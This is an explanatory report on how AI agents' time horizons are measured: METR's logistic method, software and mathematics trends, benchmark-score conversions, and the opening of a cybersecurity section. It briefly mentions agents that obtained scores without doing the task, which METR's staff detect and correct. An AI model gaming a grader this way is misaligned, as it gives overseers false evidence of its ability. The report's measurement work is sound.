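# How AI agents' time horizons vary with the kind of task and its messiness

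## What a time horizon measures, and the figures for software

A time horizon expresses what an AI agent can do as the length of a task. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, which this report calls the human task time. An agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. "Horizon" alone means this 50% figure.

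METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper proposed it because models soon reach the top of any one benchmark and scores on different benchmarks cannot be compared, which left no good way to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. Hours of human work provide a common scale for both. METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Its data come almost entirely from software tasks, and it is an open question how far the figures hold for other kinds of work, or for software work that is as messy as a real job.

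A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current figures, warns against the common misreading that an agent with this horizon can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer steps, often writing in one go what a programmer would write and rewrite. The task must also be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

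An agent can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper but completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, inaccurately describes the horizon in passing as the longest task an agent can complete.

### The tasks and the people who time them

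The METR software suite combines three sets of tasks. The shortest are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contains tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench adds a few machine learning research problems, and METR assigns eight hours to each. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks across the three sets. Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged version METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, including 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench.

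In one SWAA task, the agent must identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, it must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, it must write custom GPU code to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, while preserving all the program's functions.

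METR measures how long a task takes humans by paying baseliners to attempt it. These are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt does not dominate. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the researchers had to use their own estimates for 21 tasks.

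The average excludes failed attempts, so when half the people who try a task fail, the average presumably understates how long the task is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised agents' horizons by 28 to 47%.

A program grades the work. Many tasks are scored only as pass or fail. When the program gives a graded score, METR converts it to a pass or fail using a human-level threshold. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the baseliner was trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the original study. METR's staff also look for runs in which the agent obtained the score without doing the task, and correct the result. Because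 scoring is automatic, the suite is limited to tasks with a clear criterion for success.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

With a human task time for every task and a success rate for every agent on it, METR fits a curve for each agent separately:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human task time, h is the agent's horizon and β is the slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers come close to 100% and large negative ones come close to 0%. If t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon by construction. With logarithms to base 2, the difference inside the brackets is the number of doublings between t and h, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

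Suppose that an agent has a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A task of 200 minutes lies one doubling beyond the horizon, so x is −0.6 and the predicted success rate is about 35%. At 400 minutes x is −1.2 and the rate is 23%. For the 80% horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed four times in five, x has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and a task that many doublings shorter than 100 minutes takes about 20 minutes. (With natural logarithms throughout, the same curve would have a slope of 0.87, which is worth knowing before comparing slopes from different sources.)

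A gap of this size is normal. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.7 and 0.54. METR first estimated the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (figures from METR's report on the model, cited by the forum user tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). The choice of success rate thus greatly affects the horizon's length but hardly affects the trend. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

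The curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere the relation is close to METR's straight line. By their account, an agent needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

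An agent's 50% time horizon is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty for the agent, so it usually does not have an even chance of success on a particular task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon as first measured. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to use GPT-5 for a particular two-hour job therefore learns little from the 50% figure, and repeated attempts will help only if the job is one of those with mixed results.

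### The software trend

The longest time horizon of any available model rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers the estimates for all models together and has little effect on the slope.

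Later estimates show faster growth. When it released Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) again found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, compared with about 7 at 131 days and about 17 at 89 days.

Some of this acceleration comes from the new tasks. On the old suite, the corresponding figures were 165 and 109 days. The change of suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper even though the models are the same. Still, both suites show shorter doubling times in the later years. Errors in the human task times do not seem to explain the acceleration. ErnestScribbler treated those times in several different ways, and the doubling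 time always changed by less than 10%. That reanalysis could not check whether METR had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

The horizons below all come from the 1.1 suite.

| Model | Horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
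| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, includes this correction. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). It is so wide that the jump from the preceding models could be real or largely noise.

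### Why the measurement stops at about 16 hours

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it cannot. METR is running out of tasks that the best agents cannot do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models do so well on it that its results hardly distinguish between them. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

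Once an agent solves many of the longest tasks, the results barely constrain the right-hand side of its curve, and its horizon starts to depend on details that should matter little. METR (2026) worked through several of these details for Opus 4.6 in a note on its modelling assumptions. Opus 4.6, like other models, sometimes fails at very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them flattens the curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours.

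A few tasks can have as large an effect. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions are public reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR guesses that the drop simply reflects how few tasks there are.

The human task times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Baseliners supplied measured times for only five of the 31 longest, and the rest are estimates. METR reckons that four out of five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Because the times are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which inflate the highest horizons. One attempt to correct for this noise by simulation lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR puts little weight on the exact number.

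METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. The horizons in the table all predate these additions.

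### Relative to which tasks, and to whom

Every time horizon is relative to a set of tasks and a group of people. GPT-5's horizon in METR's tables rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes mainly because METR revised its suite, adding more tasks of the same general kind. Testing agents on different work could change the figure far more. The suite's tasks are also less messy than most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks in the suite, even when the tasks were equally long.

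METR compares its human baseliners to a new employee or freelance contractor who is competent but has never seen the project. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so the same task could count as half an hour or most of a working day, depending on who was timed.

The formula isn't specific to programming, so anyone with human task times and agents' success rates for another benchmark can fit the same curve. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

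## Estimating a horizon from published benchmark scores

METR's software time horizons are based on timed human attempts and repeated agent runs, which are expensive and which few other benchmarks offer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, reduces this expense by converting models' existing scores on nine benchmarks into time horizons. A benchmark qualified if METR could make some estimate of its human task times and if many leading models had public scores.

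METR used the same logistic curve as for software tasks, with two unknowns for each agent, the horizon h and the slope β. METR's method for estimating them depended on how detailed the published scores were.

### Scores for each task or difficulty level

For some benchmarks METR had a model's result on every task, or at least separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. It then estimated h and β together by maximum likelihood. Any pair of values for h and β predicts a success probability p for each task, and these probabilities determine how likely the model's actual successes and failures were. The best pair is the one that makes the actual results most likely. In practice one maximises the logarithm of the likelihood:

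log L = Σ [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks, and S is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeeded. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives this formula for the software suite. METR also weights each task in the suite by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen variants of one problem together count four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of sixteen times.

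When a benchmark reports scores by difficulty level, the predicted score for each level is the average of p over the human task times in that level. LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, has three levels. METR put their typical times at 8, 20 and 40 minutes and spread the times within each level evenly on a logarithmic scale from half to twice the typical time, so easy problems range from 4 to 16 minutes. Three scores are enough to determine the two unknowns, the horizon and the slope. The more sharply a model's score drops from easy to hard problems, the higher its slope.

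### A single overall score

Many leaderboards show only one percentage for the whole benchmark, which cannot determine both h and β. In these cases METR fixed β at roughly 0.6, its average on the METR software suite, and estimated only h. For a trial value of h, one calculates p for every task and averages the results. A longer horizon always raises this average, so a binary search can quickly find the h at which it matches the published score.

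Suppose a benchmark has only two tasks, one that takes people 1 minute and one that takes them 16 minutes, and a model scores 60% overall. With β at 0.6, a trial horizon of 4 minutes predicts an average of 50%, which is too low, and 16 minutes predicts 71%, which is too high. The search ends at 7.7 minutes, where the predicted pass rates are 85% on the short task and 35% on the long one, for an average of 60%.

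If the true slope were 1.2, the same score would mean success rates of about 97% and 23%, and a horizon of 7.9 minutes. The wrong slope would thus hardly matter. For a score of 90%, however, it matters a great deal:

| Overall score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 60% | 7.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| 90% | 92 minutes | 36 minutes |

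At a score of 50%, the slope has no effect because the horizon lies midway between the two tasks on the logarithmic scale. At 90%, the model must be passing the 16-minute task about 80% of the time, so its horizon lies beyond the longest task in the benchmark. How far beyond depends on how slowly success falls off with task length, which METR had to assume. METR warns that the method can produce large errors far from the benchmark's median task length, and that many of the study's horizons are extrapolations beyond the range of the tasks.

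The error is just as serious at the low end. OSWorld is a benchmark of ordinary tasks on a desktop computer. When it came out, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *OSWORLD*). A score this low implies a horizon well below the typical task length, where a wrong slope can easily change the result by a factor of two or three.

Later work gives some support for using one slope for all models. In its 2026 note, METR found that a single slope for all agents predicted results on held-out families of software tasks better than a separate slope for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of the 12 measures they used. Both results suggest that agents share a slope within one set of tasks, but they don't show whether the slope from software tasks also holds for desktop tasks or robotics.

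### Corrections for guessing and for human failure

A model can pass a multiple-choice question by luck. METR therefore added to the curve a parameter c, the probability of guessing right. The usual formula, which exam designers also use, is

p = c + (1 − c) σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

METR set c to zero for questions with free answers and to 1/n for questions with n options. For the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000. On four-option questions at its horizon, a model should score 62.5%, because it solves half of them and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest. If the two tasks in the example were four-option questions, a score of 60% would give a horizon of 3.2 minutes instead of 7.7.

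The second correction accounts for failed human attempts, which the original paper left out of its averages. In the July study, METR divided the average time by the human success rate wherever it had one. This gives the expected total time if people try the task one after another until someone succeeds. If an attempt takes 10 minutes and half of people fail, the task counts as 20 minutes.

METR made this correction for three benchmarks: OSWorld, the AIME and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems). People completed 72.36% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, so METR divided all its task times by 0.7236. This raises the median time from about 112 seconds, according to the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, to roughly 155 seconds. Because the factor is the same for every task, it makes each model's horizon 38% longer and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

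METR did not make this correction for its own software suite because it judged that many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as lacking the relevant expertise or not trying hard. METR acknowledges that this may make software horizons look short compared with those in other domains. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which did count the failures, suggests that the effect is substantial.

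### Which benchmarks count, and how METR drew the trend

A horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, which ruled out video questions. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%, compared with 82% at a slope of 0.6. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of less than three minutes, so neither figure would be much use for judging what the model can do. METR also left out a few models with slopes below 0.25 on benchmarks that it kept.

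METR can apply the rule only where the scores are detailed enough to estimate a slope. If a benchmark has only overall scores, METR assumes a slope of 0.6 and the benchmark passes automatically, even if the length of its tasks has little to do with their difficulty. The first experiment on METR's list of possible future work is to collect results for individual tasks on OSWorld, MATH, WebArena (tasks on websites) and RLBench (tasks for a simulated robot arm), to test how strongly length and difficulty are related there.

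To draw a trend, METR kept only models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model on the same benchmark. It then fitted a linear spline, a line made of straight segments, to their horizons and release dates. For the doubling times in one of its charts, METR measured how long this line took to climb from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of task length in the benchmark, or through part of that range if the data covered less. If the range runs from 1 minute to 64 minutes, it spans six doublings, so a climb of two years would mean a doubling time of four months.

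Measuring the doubling time only within the range of task lengths excludes the most extrapolated horizons, but the trend still depends on which models were tested. The earliest model in the LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its generation. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. If so, the trend starts too low and rises too fast. Leaderboards also mix results from different agent software, so some of the progress they show may come from better tools rather than better models. Epoch AI avoids this problem by testing every model in a standard way, and METR used its scores for GPQA, the AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

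### Where the human task times came from

All these calculations need a human time for every task, or at least an idea of how the times vary across the benchmark. The sources for these times range from timed attempts to what Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, remembered from preparing for job interviews.

| Data set | Kind of task | Source of the human task times | Correction for human failure |
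|---|---|---|---|
| METR software suite | Software and machine learning | Measured attempts for most tasks, researchers' estimates for the rest | None |
| WebArena | Using websites | Published recordings of people doing the tasks | None |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | Average of two experts' times, which come with the benchmark | None |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in open-source software | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code | None |
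| OSWorld | Using desktop programs | Lengths of demonstrations in the benchmark's paper | Same factor for all tasks |
| RLBench | Moving objects with a simulated robot arm | Lengths of the demonstrations for 18 tasks | None |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Kwa's own attempts at 28 problems | By difficulty level |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | Rule of thumb for dividing up the exam time | By question, with assumed success rates |
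| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's typical times on similar problems | None |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | None |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance driven, converted at assumed speeds | None |

The AIME shows how much such choices can matter. The exam has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. METR assumed that the longest question needs five times as much time as the shortest, with the rest evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the times add up to 180 minutes, the first question takes just under 5 minutes and the last about 24. METR then divided each time by the success rate it expected on that question from a contestant who gets about 10 questions right, a score that ranks among roughly the best 250 in the United States. Those rates fall from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. This widens the range of times from fivefold to nearly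 fiftyfold, and the last question counts as about four hours, longer than the whole exam.

This correction stretches the scale, unlike the single factor for OSWorld. A model moving from the easy to the hard questions passes through more doublings than it would with uncorrected times, so its trend looks steeper. METR chose this level of ability to roughly match the people the other human times are based on, and notes that the best contestants would have given shorter times. The choice is reasonable, but a growth rate for the AIME partly reflects assumptions about a hypothetical contestant.

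For MATH, Kwa built a small app and timed himself without a calculator until he had at least four problems at each of the five difficulty levels. He got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used the times that easy, medium and hard problems on the practice site LeetCode had typically taken him. These times are too short if the benchmark now contains more problems from Codeforces, a site with much harder ones. One person's pace is also an unreliable guide to a task's length. In its 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts by its baseliners fell within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging over several problems removes some of this noise, but it cannot correct for a person who is generally fast or slow.

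Errors in the estimated human times have probably made horizons on SWE-bench Verified appear to grow faster than they do. OpenAI's annotators sorted its 500 problems by how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Kwa and colleagues compared these estimates with their own contractors' times and found that the estimates were too low, particularly for the easiest problems. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so these underestimates lower their horizons more than those of strong models. In the original paper, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and the underestimates probably account for part of that difference.

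Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, object that the July method relies on "benchmark-specific heuristics" and on strong assumptions about the tasks. They instead infer human task times from models' results. First they estimate each task's difficulty for models, using only which models solved which tasks. On METR's original 170 tasks, where the human times are known, this difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). They then use the fitted line to convert difficulty into minutes on benchmarks that have no human times. On SWE-bench Verified, their predicted times rise from one of the annotators' categories to the next. They also reproduce a doubling time of about six months.

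This removes the need to time people on the tasks, as Kwa did, but it assumes that difficulty and human time are related in the new benchmark just as they are in METR's software tasks. If they were unrelated, as seems to be the case for video questions, the method would still assign every task a plausible number of minutes. The July method is cruder, but its human times do not come from the models' results, so it can reveal when difficulty is unrelated to human time, wherever detailed scores exist.

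### Checks on the method

METR tested the shortcut on data sets for which it also had better information. In every test it set β to 0.6, even where it knew the true slope was different.

On the METR software suite, horizons estimated from overall scores alone differed from the original estimates by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. METR attributes most of the difference to task-family weights, which the shortcut ignores. However, this suite is an especially easy test of the shortcut because the assumed slope is the suite's own average. Its tasks also range from seconds to many hours, so few models score close to 0% or 100%.

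The shortcut worked less well on LiveCodeBench, whose true slope is far above 0.6, at least on Kwa's estimates of the human times. METR notes that for the slope to match that of its own suite, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, whereas Kwa estimates that they take five times as long. The shortcut therefore exaggerated the horizons of high-scoring models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and made the trend too steep. The two-task example shows how large such an error can be when the best score rises from 60% to 90% in a year. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon doubles 3.6 times, or once every 3.4 months, while with a slope of 1.2 it doubles 2.2 times, or once every five and a half months.

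For the AIME, METR compared Epoch AI's results on individual questions with overall scores that it had collected online from similar benchmarks. The overall scores again gave a steeper trend. METR attributes this to missing scores for models from early 2024, a gap in the data that would remain even if the slope were right.

The result for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is puzzling. METR reports that the shortcut made this trend steeper too, and attributes this to the best models having a true slope below 0.6. But a lower true slope should make the shortcut's trend too shallow. At a high score, a flatter curve means a longer horizon, as the 90% row in the table of the two-task example shows, so assuming 0.6 should underestimate the best models' horizons. METR also introduces LiveCodeBench as "the opposite" case but then describes a steeper trend there as well, so "steeper" may be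 a mistake in one of the two places. Differences between the two collections of GPQA scores could also contribute.

All four comparisons test how METR turned scores into horizons, but not the human task times. METR says the trends are fairly sensitive to how those times are distributed. Checking them would require new timed attempts by people, an expense the study was designed to avoid.

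## Mathematics, science questions, competitive programming and cybersecurity

METR's July 2025 study found that time horizons in mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were similar to those in software. On MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, as on METR's own software suite, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR considers the figure for any single benchmark noisy and gives more weight to the pattern across benchmarks. Newer work reports horizons for mathematics problems with recorded human times. In cybersecurity, three groups have run models on tasks specifically to measure horizons, and their results depend heavily on the set-up.

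### Four benchmarks with short, checkable answers

Each competition problem in MATH has a short final answer. Kwa had worked without code or other tools, and METR left out models that had used them.

METR estimates that the longest AI time horizon on Mock AIME, a set of practice exams in the format of the AIME, doubled about every three months, or grew about sixteenfold in a year. This rate is partly due to METR's allowance for contestants who fail.

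GPQA Diamond asks multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that call for graduate-level knowledge. Each has four options.

In LiveCodeBench, a model writes a program to solve a stated puzzle, and a set of tests checks the program. The maintainers keep adding problems so that models are less likely to have been trained on them, and METR used those from November 2024 to May 2025. Kwa estimates that the hardest of these take at most 80 minutes, so any horizon above that is an extrapolation. METR suspects that the slope is so steep because hard LiveCodeBench problems are harder in ways other than being longer. For example, a 40-minute puzzle may need an unusual idea where an eight-minute one needs only a standard method, in which case the time a puzzle takes partly reflects how much ingenuity it needs.

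The tasks in all four benchmarks are unusually tidy. The question contains everything the solver needs apart from general knowledge, nothing changes while the solver works, and a program can check the answer in seconds. METR expects such tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field. One reason is that they are easy to run and score, so models can readily improve at them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. A two-hour horizon on contest problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can do two hours of a mathematician's or chemist's ordinary work.

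### Why the best models have no horizon on GPQA Diamond

Researchers can usually still estimate the best models' time horizons on a saturated benchmark, though the estimates are uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, however, the slope of success against expert time disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored high and did hardly any worse on questions that had taken the experts longer. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model with a low score, appeared to do clearly worse on those questions.

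A made-up example shows why this rules out a horizon. If a model answers 92% of ten-minute questions and 90% of 80-minute questions after the correction for guessing, its odds of failure barely change over three doublings of length, and the slope is only about 0.08. A logistic curve with this slope falls to 50% at a human task time of about 19,000 years. If the model had scored 85% on the longer questions, its horizon would be nine days. A handful of questions could make this difference, and neither number would describe the model sensibly.

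METR therefore left the models with the flattest curves out of its trend. The reason for the flat curves is less clear. METR notes that GPQA Diamond has few questions and a narrow range of human times, which makes the relation between human time and success hard to measure for any model. Another possibility is label noise, meaning errors in the answer key. A model that knows the subject will be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key, however long the question takes an expert, and once the model gets nearly everything else right, such questions make up most of its failures. After OpenAI's o3-mini showed a high horizon with a low slope, METR listed label noise as something to test.

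By mid-2025, the problem affected only some of the benchmarks in the group. On LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME, as on METR's software suite, strong and weak models had similar slopes. For later work, METR suggested FrontierMath, a collection of much harder mathematics problems, because at the time it had a far higher ceiling than other question-and-answer benchmarks. A higher ceiling delays saturation, but calculating a time horizon would also require data on how long the problems take humans.

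### Mathematics with recorded human times

Project Euler is a website for problems that combine mathematics and programming. A solver typically has to find a mathematical shortcut, write a program that uses it and submit a single number. The site publicly records how long after a problem's publication each registered user first submits the right answer. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) combined these times with the MathArena project's data on 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

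For each problem, Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest human times as the human task time. They ignored slower solvers because times are measured from the problem's publication, so someone who appears to have needed two days may have started on the second day. They then fitted METR's logistic curve. The horizon was 4.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three had 80% horizons of about 1.3 hours.

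In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the longest horizon, between five and six minutes. A line through the seven models that set a new record over the following year gives a doubling time of about 75 days. Holmes and Schmitt offer this as a description of that year, not as a stable law. The models did not all face the same problems, because MathArena stopped testing a model on new problems once its developer had released a successor. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore attempted only 28 of the 50.

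The length of the horizons depends heavily on which people set the human times:

| Human times taken from | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest solver | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Five fastest | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Ten fastest | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Twenty fastest | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fifty fastest | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

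Between the first row and the last, the average human time for a problem grows about twelvefold, while GPT-5.4's horizon grows fortyfold. The horizon presumably grows more because few problems lie near it. When human times are based on the five fastest solvers, only three or four of the 50 problems are longer than the horizon of any of these models. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 therefore runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours, and the order of the models is uncertain.

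Comparing the horizons in the table directly with those for software is of little use, because the human times were measured differently. METR timed competent professionals who were new to the task, whereas Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers on a site full of enthusiasts. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite and 3.4 hours on Project Euler, but using the fifty fastest solvers would make its Project Euler horizon far longer than its METR one. Those solvers' times probably include hours when they had not yet started, though. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI, particularly on the later problems, which would make the human times too short and the horizons too low.

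Additional software around a model can affect its time horizon as much as the choice of people does. GPT-5 alone had a horizon of 34 minutes, but 1.4 hours inside a program that broke problems into parts and organised repeated attempts. For Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, a similar program coincided with an increase from about 20 minutes to 1.7 hours. Holmes and Schmitt do not treat this as a controlled comparison, because the number of attempts also differed. The programs could submit several answers and receive feedback on whether each was right, as human users can, while the models alone could submit only one.

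### How success and effort change on longer problems

METR's curve describes how success declines as tasks get longer but does not explain why. One explanation is that a long task has many steps, and a serious mistake at any of them ruins the result. METR credits the philosopher Toby Ord with observing that this implies an exponential curve instead of a logistic one. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in each minute of human work, the model's success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life.

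Holmes and Schmitt fitted an exponential curve to the Project Euler results. It gave GPT-5.4 a half-life of 4.1 hours, close to the 50% horizon of 4.3 hours from the logistic curve. On an exponential curve, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5.4 that is 1.3 hours, almost exactly what the logistic curve gives. On METR's software tasks, the 80% horizon is usually a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, so success there declines more gradually as tasks get longer.

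The good fit only modestly supports the explanation, because it uses averages over six groups of problems, and the fit is much worse for some models, including GPT-5. A constant rate of mistakes is also surprising on Project Euler, because its problems often depend on one insight and little can go wrong after that.

Holmes and Schmitt also used these data to test a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that the time machines need to find a proof grows much faster with the proof's length than the time people need. They measured machine effort in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For each problem, they divided all the tokens a model had generated, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. Growth faster than human time would fit Gowers's proposal, but GPT-5.4's tokens per correct answer grew more slowly, roughly as human time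 to the power 0.64. A problem that took people ten times as long took the model only about 4.4 times as many tokens.

The test covers only problems that a model solved at least half the time. Holmes and Schmitt also suggest that people spend much of their time writing and correcting code, which models do quickly. A model could therefore be slower than people at the mathematics but still make up time over the whole problem. For the same reason, the Project Euler horizon partly measures programming, so treating it as independent evidence about mathematics would be risky.

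### Three measurements of cybersecurity

A software engineer and two organisations have applied time horizons to offensive cybersecurity, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-funded study by an Australian software engineer, found horizons far below METR's for software. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* in 2026, and Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress on its own set of tasks and gives its estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

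| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five sets | 291, from seven sets | AISI's "narrow cyber suite", up to 12 hours long |
| Human task times | Mostly estimates made with AI help; competition records for one set | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Timed experts for over a third; expert estimates for the rest |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
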